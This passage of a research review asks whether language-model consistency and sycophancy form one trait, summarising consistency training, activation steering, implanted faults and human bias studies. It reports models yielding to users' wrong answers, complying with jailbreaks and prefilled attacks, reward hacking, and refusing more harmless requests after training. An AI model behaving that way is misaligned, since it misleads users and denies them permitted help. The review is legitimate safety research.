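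If related models resemble each other on both tests, a correlation is less certain than the number of models suggests. With $n$ models in families of $m$, the effective number of cases is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c_1c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how alike the members of a family are on each test, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical scores. For 40 models in eight families of five, with a resemblance of 0.6 on both tests, this gives about 16. A correlation of 0.4 over 40 unrelated models has an interval from 0.10 to 0.63. Over 16, the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.75 and includes zero.

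Testing the same models on more datasets doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) correlated six aspects of reasoning across 28 observations, from seven models tested on four datasets each. The paper warns that these observations are not fully independent and calls its results indicative rather than conclusive. It also found that measures based on the final answer correlated fairly strongly with one another, while measures taken from the written reasoning behaved differently. The final-answer measures could agree simply because they draw on the same piece of output.

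Researchers can reduce the problem of related models by averaging each family's scores before correlating them, or by reporting correlations within and between families separately. A link that appears only between families might come from something one company does in training.

### A design that could separate the explanations

Campbell and Fiske's *multitrait-multimethod matrix* helps researchers tell whether two scores agree because they share a trait or because they share a method. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates the correlations between all the scores. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study that uses the technique, lists the rules for reading the matrix. A test should agree most with a repeat of itself. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should agree more closely than measures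 of different traits, even when the latter share a method.

For language models, the traits would be steadiness under paraphrase, order, framing and pressure. The methods could be multiple-choice questions scored automatically and free-text questions marked by people, or by a language-model judge if it were accurate enough. The competing explanations then predict different patterns, after allowing for unreliability and holding capability fixed.

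| Pair of scores | One consistency trait | Four separate traits | Only a shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by multiple choice, paraphrase by free text | High | High | Low |
| Paraphrase by multiple choice, pressure by multiple choice | High | Low | High |
| Paraphrase by multiple choice, pressure by free text | High | Low | Low |

The last row matters most because a high correlation between paraphrase and pressure results would be hard to explain without a common trait when the two tests have different formats. Most existing comparisons belong in the middle row, where a correlation could come from either a common trait or a shared method. For example, all seven pressure types in the medical study used multiple-choice questions.

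Capability belongs in the matrix as a fifth trait, measured by the same two methods, which gives 10 scores and 45 correlations. The study would need many unrelated models because its conclusion depends on differences between correlations, which are harder to estimate than the correlations themselves. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.3 takes at least about 55 unrelated models, if the two estimates are treated as independent. With fewer model families than that, researchers might do better to train copies of one model in different ways to create differences between them.

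Researchers have already applied the matrix to language models, mainly to study personality. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required a model's extraversion scores on two questionnaires to agree. Their correlation had to exceed their correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlated two questionnaires across 25 models, then compared the models' self-reports with ratings of 2,500 of their responses and found that self-reports and behaviour diverged. Agreement between two questionnaires is a weaker test than agreement between a questionnaire and behaviour, because two questionnaires are similar methods. The same would be true of two multiple-choice tests of consistency.

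The design also requires deciding what counts as a trait and what counts as a method, and that decision can settle the dispute in advance. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a matrix in which "instability and sensitivity" is a single trait. Paraphrasing, assigning the model a persona, extending the conversation and switching languages are methods of measuring it. If a model were unstable across languages but steady under paraphrase, they would attribute the difference to the method rather than to a second trait. Under that rule, low correlations between kinds of perturbation would show only that the methods were poor and could never count against a common trait.

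If each kind of perturbation is treated as a possible trait and the test format as the method, consistency could still be one trait or several. Xu, Han and colleagues made a similar comparison on a smaller scale, across tasks instead of models. They found that two disturbances affected more similar sets of tasks when they changed the same part of an agent's input, such as the written procedures, than when they were of the same type, such as missing information. Even so, each of the 12 combinations of input part and disturbance type affected a distinct set of tasks.

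## Experiments that train for consistency or steer internal activations

Scores on two consistency tests can correlate across models because some models are bigger, because some come from the same company, or because the scores share a cause. Researchers can rule out the first two explanations by changing one model and testing it before and after. If a single mechanism underlies several failures, changing it should affect all of them.

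An experiment that trains a model to avoid one kind of inconsistency has to measure that kind as well as the others, because training that fails on its target can't be expected to improve anything else. It also needs a control copy of the model that receives neutral training. In Chua and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, training the model to ignore suggested answers also appeared to reduce its failures when it was asked "Are you sure?" The control model showed about a third of that improvement, so that part did not come from learning to ignore the suggestions.

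### Matching answers and matching activations

Irpan and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to ignore a cue. Both use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, and the wrapped prompt adds a cue, such as a statement that the user prefers a wrong answer.

*Output matching*, which follows Chua and colleagues' method, has three steps:

1. The original model answers the clean prompt.
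2. The researchers attach that answer to the wrapped prompt.
3. They train the model on these examples, so that it becomes more likely to give the same answer when the cue is present.

If $y$ is the answer to the clean prompt, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{output}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is low when the model has read the cue and still gives a high probability to every token of its original answer.

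*Activation matching* ignores the answer and works on the model's processing of the prompt. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Training pulls the activations on the wrapped prompt towards those that the original model had on the clean one:

$$L_{\text{activation}} = \underset{t,\,l}{\text{average}}\; \left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \right\rVert^2.$$

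Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ is the original model's fixed weights. The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share, such as the question that follows the user's remark. Training on every token position made the model's behaviour unstable.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked that activations mattered. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on clean prompts, then replaced its activations on the wrapped prompts with the clean ones. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. This is about the highest rate it could reach, because it answers only 61% of these four-option questions correctly without a cue. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it would pick the suggested answer 13% of the time by coincidence. Copying a single layer's activations raised the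 rate to only 65%, which suggests that the cue affects the answer through many layers.

The table shows the results of training. Each model had one set of training runs for sycophancy and another for jailbreaks.

| Model | Chose the user's wrong answer: before | After output matching | After activation matching | Jailbreaks that succeeded: before | After output matching | After activation matching |
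|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 54.4% | 2.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 71.3% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.0% | 26.7% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |

On the Gemma models, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, by 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less sycophantic, output matching reduced it by 3 points and activation matching by less than one, which is within the margin of error. Output matching did much better than activation matching against jailbreaks on every model. The latter may have been at a disadvantage because some jailbreaks add text at the end of the prompt, which leaves almost no shared ending to compare.

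A model can become harder to jailbreak without becoming more consistent. After output matching, Gemini answered 73% of a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98%. Part of what it had learned was to refuse more often, which lowers a jailbreak score whether or not the model treats equivalent requests alike. Irpan and colleagues attribute some of the increase in refusals to how they chose their final models, and expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would correct it.

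The two methods also worked differently inside the model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to match outputs, it became less sycophantic, but its activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. Activation matching brought the activations closer together but hardly changed the output loss. Different internal changes can therefore produce the same improvement in behaviour, so we can't infer what caused the inconsistency from the fact that a method reduced it.

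Irpan and colleagues reduced both sycophancy and jailbreaks with the same method, but they trained against each failure separately, so their results don't show whether reducing one also reduces the other.

### Whether a repair carries over

Pres and colleagues predicted that training on some consistency relations would improve others. A follow-up, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained five models against sycophancy and jailbreaks and tested a version of this prediction on one of them, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers trained each copy of the model against one failure, then ran four tests on every copy. The tests measured sycophancy, jailbreaks, frustration, and how much more often the model complied with harmful requests when an attacker supplied the opening of its reply. In the frustration test, a user rejected the model's replies for up to 20 turns while a judge model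 rated from 0 to 10 how frustrated the replies sounded. Lower scores are better on all four tests.

| Trained against | Sycophancy (untrained model = 1) | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Frustration | Extra compliance after a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
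| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Nine of these results involve a failure that the training didn't target. Performance improved substantially in five, barely changed in two and got worse in two. In the most promising case, training against jailbreaks cut sycophancy by more than half, even though the training included no sycophancy prompts.

But jailbreaks succeeded as often after the same training as before it. This doesn't fit well with the paper's suggestion that the model learned a steadier way of refusing that works against several kinds of manipulation. Because the comparison is with a model that had no further training, some of the fall in sycophancy could come from further training in general, as it did in Chua and colleagues' control.

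The failures that became worse are harder to explain with a single trait. Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. According to the paper, the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is appropriate when a user is impatient but not when a request is dangerous. Training against sycophancy increased frustration, even though both tests involve a user who disagrees with the model. Whether training against one failure also reduced another seems to have depended on whether the two tests rewarded the same kind of reply.

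Some of the differences between rows may come from the training method rather than the failure each copy was trained against. The copy trained against sycophancy was trained with a variant of activation matching, and the other two with output matching. In the paper's separate analysis of Gemma 3 4B, three variants of activation matching changed the model in similar directions, while output matching changed it in a different direction.

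None of the four tests reworded a question, reordered its options or changed its frame. Chua and colleagues did test order, and found that training models to resist suggested answers left their sensitivity to order almost unchanged.

Transfer between different forms of pressure has better support. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models to resist users who claim authority. For each question $Q$, they wrote two passages of evidence, $C$ and $C'$, that support opposite conclusions. With $\pi$ for the model's distribution of replies and $P$ for a message that applies pressure, they wanted the model to satisfy two conditions:

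$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid C, Q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q).$$

The two requirements are that pressure should not change a model's answer and that evidence should. Output matching enforces only a version of the first, so a model could satisfy it by ignoring everything in the prompt except the question. Mohsin and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning with a reward for each requirement and penalties for hedging and automatic agreement.

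Mohsin and colleagues then tested the models on SycophancyEval, an earlier benchmark with forms of pressure that the training didn't include. The models' tendency to follow a wrong answer hinted at in the question fell by up to 17 points. This external test is more informative than the study's own scores, which rely on a language model that also helped calculate the rewards. They conclude that they changed a general mechanism of social agreement. Their results fit that reading, but such a mechanism could affect responses to every form of pressure without affecting responses to paraphrase or option order.

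### When consistency training increases sycophancy

Africa and Mani asked what happens if the model has a fault before the consistency training starts. They deliberately gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models:

- *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- *emergent misalignment*, or broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice
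- reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews
- sycophancy, in the form of confirming a user's wrong arithmetic

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were output matching and activation matching. The other five had the model produce its own training answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts, keeping only answers that agreed across formats, or revising its own draft. The table shows how often each fault became less common after training.

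| Fault | All seven methods | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of runs | 95% | 100% |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 35% | 10% |

The five methods that produce new answers reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. Activation matching, which eliminated much of the reward hacking, increased the rate of sycophancy by an average of 19 points.

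These shares count a fall of one point the same as a fall of fifty. The runs are also not fully independent, since they come from seven base models and repeat most combinations five times. The direction of the effect on sycophancy is still clear, but its size depends heavily on the models tested. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to act as assistants, but made almost no difference in the versions that had.

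Africa and Mani give a condition for when picking the best of several answers will amplify a fault. Suppose a method draws $k$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score $s$, such as the model's confidence. Let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{answer is faulty} \mid \text{score} = s).$$

If $\eta$ rises with $s$, so that higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, selection makes the fault more common, and more so as $k$ grows. Selection makes the fault less common if $\eta$ falls with $s$. For example, suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake and always score higher than the rest. The best of three answers is then sycophantic unless none of the three is, so the probability of a sycophantic answer is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%. If sycophantic answers always scored lower, it would be 12.5%.

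In the experiments, though, this condition explained little. The share of faulty answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores, so selection alone could not have changed it by more than that. Yet some methods changed reward hacking by more than 20 points. Drawing only one answer, which leaves nothing to select, often worked as well as drawing several.

Africa and Mani think the main cause is that the new training answers differ as a group from the model's usual output. As a check, they trained each model on its own most likely answers, without scoring, selecting or revising them. Reward hacking fell by 7 points, but sycophancy hardly changed. Simple self-training may therefore explain some of the reduction in reward hacking, while the increase in sycophancy seems to require something more. This difference fits their expectation about stable faults, since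 sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

These results are compatible with Irpan and colleagues' because the two studies started with different models. Output matching trains a model to answer the wrapped prompt as it answers the clean one. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually free of sycophancy, so copying those answers removed it. Africa and Mani started with models that they had made sycophantic, and they report that even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, so copying them would spread the sycophancy.

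Part of that explanation remains unclear, because the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's published example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model no claim to agree with. Perhaps the model had learned to validate and praise whatever it was asked, and copying that style made it more likely to endorse a wrong answer too.

The most informative results on whether consistency is a single trait come from methods that never compare prompts with and without a user's opinion. These methods reward agreement between a model's own attempts or between answer formats. They made models more likely to endorse a user's mistake. If they also made the models more consistent across attempts or formats, then one kind of consistency rose as another fell. However, the evidence comes from models with an artificial fault, and mostly from base models.

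### Directions for agreement and praise

Retraining changes many things in a model at once. Researchers can make a narrower change by finding a pattern of activations that accompanies a behaviour, then adding or removing that pattern while the model runs. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this technique, called *steering*, to test whether sycophancy is a single behaviour. They compared three things a model might do after a user makes a claim:

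- *sycophantic agreement*, or repeating the claim when it is false
- *genuine agreement*, or repeating the claim when it is true
- *sycophantic praise*, such as calling the user brilliant

The claims concerned simple arithmetic and facts that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance couldn't explain the agreement.

For each behaviour, the researchers took a set $D^+$ of examples that showed it and a set $D^-$ of examples that didn't, and recorded the activations $h(x)$ at the end of each example. The *difference-in-means* direction is the average of the first group minus the average of the second:

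$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

If a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) in examples with the behaviour and (1, 2) in examples without it, the direction would be the difference, (4, 0). On average, the first activation would be higher with the behaviour and the second would not change. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer.

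The *cosine similarity* of two directions measures how closely they align:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. In Qwen3 30B, the direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement at every layer. The similarity between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. The model seems to represent first that it is agreeing, and only in later layers whether the claim is true.

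Near-orthogonality is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. It shows that the directions have little in common, but not that the model uses them separately. To test that, Vennemeyer and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the activations at a given layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

and measured all three behaviours. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen a behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. The table shows how far the targeted behaviour moved, in percentage points averaged over layers, with the largest change in either of the others in brackets.

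| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The separation between praise and sycophantic agreement is convincing. Both were rare before steering, so either could have risen along with the other, but neither did so by much.

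It is less certain that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the models accepted nearly all true claims and almost no false ones, so the effects could look selective even if the researchers had steered a general tendency to agree. Strengthening that tendency would mainly increase agreement with false claims, because agreement with true claims was already near its maximum. Weakening it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero.

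Two further tests help with this problem. The first used harder questions from SycophancyEval, on which Qwen3 30B agreed with misinformation about half the time before steering. Steering still changed the targeted kind of agreement 2.9 to 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behaviour. In the second, a user kept pressing a false belief during a conversation. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 of a turn earlier, while steering along the direction for genuine agreement made a difference of only 0.02. The two effects were closer on the number of times the model reversed its position, which is the closest of these measures to inconsistency. Reversals rose by 0.14 per conversation with sycophantic steering and by 0.10 with steering for genuine agreement.

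Vennemeyer and colleagues make a good case that a developer could reduce flattery without reducing agreement with false claims. But they did not compare sycophancy with sensitivity to paraphrase, option order or framing. Flattery doesn't involve a change of answer, so it could be entirely separate from agreement even if agreement and those three sensitivities shared a cause.

Extending the method to paraphrase would be difficult because flattery can appear in a single reply, whereas inconsistency can be seen only by comparing replies to different wordings. Researchers could look for a direction by comparing questions whose answers change when reworded with questions whose answers don't. That direction might represent only the model's uncertainty, though, since uncertain answers are the most likely to change.

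### Remedies that help one bias and not another

Steering can also make separate faults look related. *CogBias* studied four families of bias: errors of judgement, effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and habits of response such as choosing the first option. In Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the researchers found a direction for each family and subtracted it from the model's internal activations as it ran. A direction learned from one family reduced bias almost as much in the other families (by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) as in its own (by 0.14).

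Random directions worked about as well as the learned ones, which weakens this evidence for a common mechanism. In eight comparisons, the learned directions reduced bias by 0.12 to 0.13 and random ones by 0.09 to 0.15, with no statistically significant difference in any of them. Disturbing the model's activations in almost any way lowered its bias score, and strong disturbances also damaged its ability to answer questions. At strengths low enough for Llama to keep its abilities, bias fell by only 5–9%. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results are harder to explain as general damage, because damage should have affected all three behaviours.

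*CogBias* also tried the simpler remedy of adding instructions to the prompts of these two models and GPT-4o mini, with wording that differed between families. The models became much less likely to favour the first option on opinion questions, and a score for independence from position rose by 40.5 points. Their accuracy on judgement biases fell by 4.4 points.

The improvement on opinion questions may be partly an artefact, because the researchers shuffled the options when they added the instruction. A model that always answers that living standards will "get better" picks the first option every time if the survey always lists that answer first, but only a third of the time if three options appear in random order. Its score improves although its answers haven't changed. When models compared two replies, an instruction not to let position influence the judgement made almost no difference to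 order bias, and the score for independence from position fell by 0.9 points. These two results don't show that such instructions are a general remedy, even for order effects.

The cleanest comparison tested the same instruction, to think carefully and rely on objective facts, on 30 biases in the judgement family. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the one given without the biasing information. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing effects but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

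Each figure averages three models' results on the same 100 pairs of prompts, so a gain of 6.6 points could appear by chance in at least one of the 30 biases, but a loss of 21 points is very unlikely to be chance. The instruction might also have changed the models' answers in general, which would count as bias if the comparison answers came from prompts without the instruction. Such a change would have tended to lower the framing score too, so it is unlikely to explain both results.

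## What expert surveys and studies of people add

Researchers who try to reduce sycophancy first have to decide which behaviours count, and they don't all choose the same ones. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, omission and selective emphasis. The table gives the number of papers that cover each type, and some papers cover several.

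| What the model responds to | Open form | Papers | Subtle form | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | Drops a correct answer for the user's error | 44 | Carries on without correcting the error | 11 |
| An opinion or preference | Adopts the user's view | 30 | Picks evidence that favours the user's view | 16 |
| Abilities or character | Gives unearned praise | 12 | Lowers its standards | 1 |
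| Feelings | Endorses an emotional reaction, warranted or not | 11 | Avoids feedback that might upset the user | 5 |

Most of the evidence on sycophancy therefore concerns one behaviour, giving up a correct answer, and may not apply to the others.

### What 106 experts call sycophantic

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of the 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They agreed much less when they each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

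The measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the behaviours:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between behaviours}}{\text{variance between behaviours} + \text{variance between experts} + \text{remaining variance}}.$$

The measure of agreement between experts would be 1 if they all gave each behaviour the same rating. Ye and colleagues report 0.184 (95% interval 0.117 to 0.312), so more than four-fifths of the variation in ratings came from some experts rating higher than others overall, or from experts disagreeing about particular behaviours.

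They also report 0.960 for the average of all the experts' ratings. This isn't a second finding, because it follows from the first. The reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

$$\frac{k \times \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}},$$

which is 0.960 for 106 raters and an ICC of 0.184. A large enough panel produces a stable average even if its members agree only slightly.

However, the ICC of 0.184 exaggerates the experts' disagreement. Nine of the 24 behaviours were meant as opposites of sycophancy, such as correcting the user's errors, and Ye and colleagues reversed the sign of those ratings before the analysis. If every expert gave +3 to caving in and −3 to correcting errors, both behaviours would score +3 after the reversal, and a difference on which everyone agreed would no longer add to the ICC's numerator. The published means and standard deviations imply an ICC of about 0.33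 without the reversal. That is still low, but it suggests that the experts share a rough idea of sycophancy and disagree about borderline cases.

The clearest case was changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after pushback, which experts rated 2.13 on average. Changing from an incorrect to a correct answer averaged −0.14, close to neutral, but the standard deviation was 1.75, so a good number of experts must have rated it on each side of neutral. Experts also disagree about how to treat valid corrections, a choice that strongly affected *SycEval*'s ranking of models.

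Open and subtle forms of behaviour directed at the user's position scored about the same (1.13 and 1.20). For behaviour directed at the user as a person, open forms averaged 1.15 and subtle forms 0.14. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but deferential language only 0.21. Ye and colleagues describe the experts as mixed about the subtle forms. But the individual ratings of these behaviours were not unusually spread out, so many experts may have regarded them as neither sycophantic nor the reverse. When Ye and colleagues counted all negative ratings as zero, the contrast between open and subtle forms also weakened enough that chance could explain it.

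A single-factor model fitted the experts' ratings poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.60, when researchers usually want at least 0.95. The analysis tests whether an expert who gives one behaviour a high rating also gives high ratings to the rest, so it doesn't show whether sycophancy in models is one trait or several. Models could show all 24 behaviours together however the experts rate them.

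The experts agreed more about causes. About 89% agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. If they are right, the different forms of sycophancy have a common origin, but this wouldn't explain BERT-large's inconsistency across paraphrases.

### A scale built from readers' impressions

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people in three samples to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. They began with 30 statements and kept eight, which fell into three groups:

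- *uncritical agreement*, such as supporting the user's viewpoint
- *obsequiousness*, such as excessive flattery
- *excitement*, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

Three related factors fitted the ratings better than a single factor did. Rehani and colleagues also found signs of an overall construct. A general factor could account for 70% of the variation in total scores in the second sample and 61% in the third.

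Much of that common variation probably came from the design. In those two samples, half the chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and the other half had instructions to challenge the user. One instruction changed several behaviours at once, so ratings of those behaviours rose and fell together. With two equal groups, the correlation that remains inside each group is

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{r\,s_1 s_2 - \frac{1}{4}d_1 d_2}{w_1 w_2},$$

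where $r$ is the overall correlation, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the overall standard deviations, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the gaps between the two groups' averages, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the standard deviations within a group. Agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61 in the second sample and 0.49 in the third. Applying the formula to the published averages leaves about 0.22 and 0.27. Even these remainders could come partly from readers who took against a chatbot and marked it up on everything.

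The scale measures how people perceive a conversation, which is useful when there is no right or wrong answer. It can't show that models have a single trait of sycophancy, because the ratings were never compared across a range of models. It also doesn't measure consistency, because nobody asked a chatbot the same thing twice.

When Rehani and colleagues had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, the three kinds of behaviour became harder to tell apart. People rated the flattering chatbots only 0.4 of a point higher on excitement than the challenging ones, while the models rated them about 2 points higher on the same five-point scale. A researcher who relied on automated ratings could therefore find sycophancy more unified than human readers do.

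Even for readers, the total score can obscure differences between its parts. People trusted chatbots less if they seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples) and more if they seemed excited (0.24 and 0.25). The total score barely correlated with trust (−0.08 and −0.11).

### Whether resistance to bias is one trait in people

Psychologists have long argued over whether people who resist one bias also resist others. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff published one of the main tests, Adult Decision-Making Competence, in 2007. UBC Sauder's record of the test, *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, gives a sample framing item about a pesticide that threatens 1,200 animals. One option saves 600 for certain, and the other has a 75% chance of saving 800. Participants rate their preference from 1 to 6, and later rate a version worded as losses. Other tasks include ignoring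 money already spent, judging one's own knowledge accurately, and applying a stated rule to choose a product.

In the 2007 study, people who did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the total score correlated at 0.29 with a measure of good life outcomes. The total score also correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning, so general ability may partly explain the results in people, as it may in models. The link with life outcomes remained after the researchers controlled for ability.

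In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), the same team with a fourth researcher, repeated the analysis on new participants. They gave a youth version to 416 people aged 19 and the adult version to 214 people aged 30. A single factor fitted both sets of scores well, but a one-factor model can fit well even when the tasks have little variation in common. The correlations between tasks averaged only 0.13 and 0.15. Resistance to framing had loadings of 0.30 and 0.40, so the common factor explained 9% and 16% of the differences in it.

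The factor also depended heavily on one task, applying stated rules, which had loadings of 0.75 and 0.84. This task resembles an ordinary reasoning test more than a test of bias.

Still, the total score measured something lasting. Among 146 people who took both versions, scores 11 years apart correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for ability. The correlation for framing alone was 0.17, but the youth version tested framing with just five pairs of questions, which had a reliability of about 0.2. Correcting for this would raise the correlation to between 0.4 and 0.5, though such a large correction is unreliable.

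Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 243 students on seven biases, which did not include framing, and found correlations below 0.20. They found two factors but doubted that these were robust, and they rejected a single factor of rational behaviour as implausible.

Measurement error can't explain correlations that low. Teovanović (2016), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, notes that the team used many questions per bias to make the scores reliable. Six of the seven measures had reliabilities above 0.70, so a correlation of 0.20 between two of those six would mean a true correlation below 0.29. He also argues that there was little reason to expect higher correlations, since different biases arise in different situations.

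The two teams' findings are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both found weak correlations, which were mostly positive for decision-making competence. Parker's team treated the small amount of shared variation as a construct worth measuring, while Teovanović's team emphasized the much larger amount specific to each bias. In *Dimensions of Decision Making*, Ceschi et al. (2019) criticize earlier factor solutions of both kinds for relying more on theory than on evidence.

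### Replications, and a clue about changeable people

Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, added framing to the seven biases and tested 157 French students. The correlations were again low, with none above 0.22. Two factors explained 22% of the variation, and framing was the only bias that loaded on one of them. This means little because the framing score had a reliability of only 0.15. In a second study of 104 adults, Berthet used more problems and raised the reliability to 0.74. Framing then correlated at 0.06 with overconfidence and −0.10 with *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. This is better evidence that susceptibility to framing is largely separate from those two biases.

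Berthet also changed the scoring. The 2007 test takes the absolute difference between a person's two ratings, so a change in either direction counts, as in a change rate. Berthet's score works like the signed shift. Movement towards the gamble when the options mention losses counts as framing, and movement the other way is subtracted.

The absolute score was the more reliable of the two, at 0.50 against 0.15 in the first study and 0.81 against 0.74 in the second. So some people may change their answers more than others, whichever direction the frame shifts those answers. That would be closer to a general trait of inconsistency than anything found in the correlations between biases. But people who favour the ends of a rating scale would also show larger absolute differences, so the result doesn't prove that such a trait exists.

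A single cause of framing effects has also been hard to find. One candidate is a habit of relying on quick intuition, but *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* found that thinking style has a very small to small influence on framing effects.

### Borrowing the methods without the factors

Studies of people show that a test can easily create or conceal a factor. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) wrote two versions of a questionnaire, each with one question on each of 13 biases, and divided 1,279 people between the two. The versions tested the same biases in different words but produced very different factors. A second study, with 527 people and three existing questions for each of seven biases, had similar results. A benchmark that tests each kind of consistency with a single template could mislead in the same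 way. Using several wordings per test and publishing the reliability of each score would guard against this.

Models are easier to test than people because they can answer each version of a problem without remembering the other. People may remember the gain version when they reach the loss version, and give the same answer because they want to look consistent. Aczel and colleagues note that framing effects are smaller when the same person sees both versions. A researcher can give a model each version in a new conversation and repeat the test hundreds of times, so the score for each model can be very reliable.

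Repetition doesn't add independent cases, however. A study of people can recruit hundreds who grew up separately, while models are few and share training data and methods. Models also differ in ability far more than students in a class do. In Parker and colleagues' adult sample, resistance to framing correlated at 0.03 to 0.35 with the other five tasks. In the 45 models that Knipper and colleagues tested, it correlated at 0.31 to 0.88 with resistance to three other biases. The tasks were different, but one would expect higher correlations in a sample that ranges from very small models to leading commercial ones, much as testing children and adults together would make most mental skills look related.

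## Whether one consistency score can be valid

A developer choosing between two models may want one number for consistency. Averaging several tests gives a *composite score*. This score can estimate a single trait that influences every test, but only if the tests correlate. It can also summarise several separate risks, which doesn't require the tests to correlate, but whoever builds the score must then justify each test's weight.

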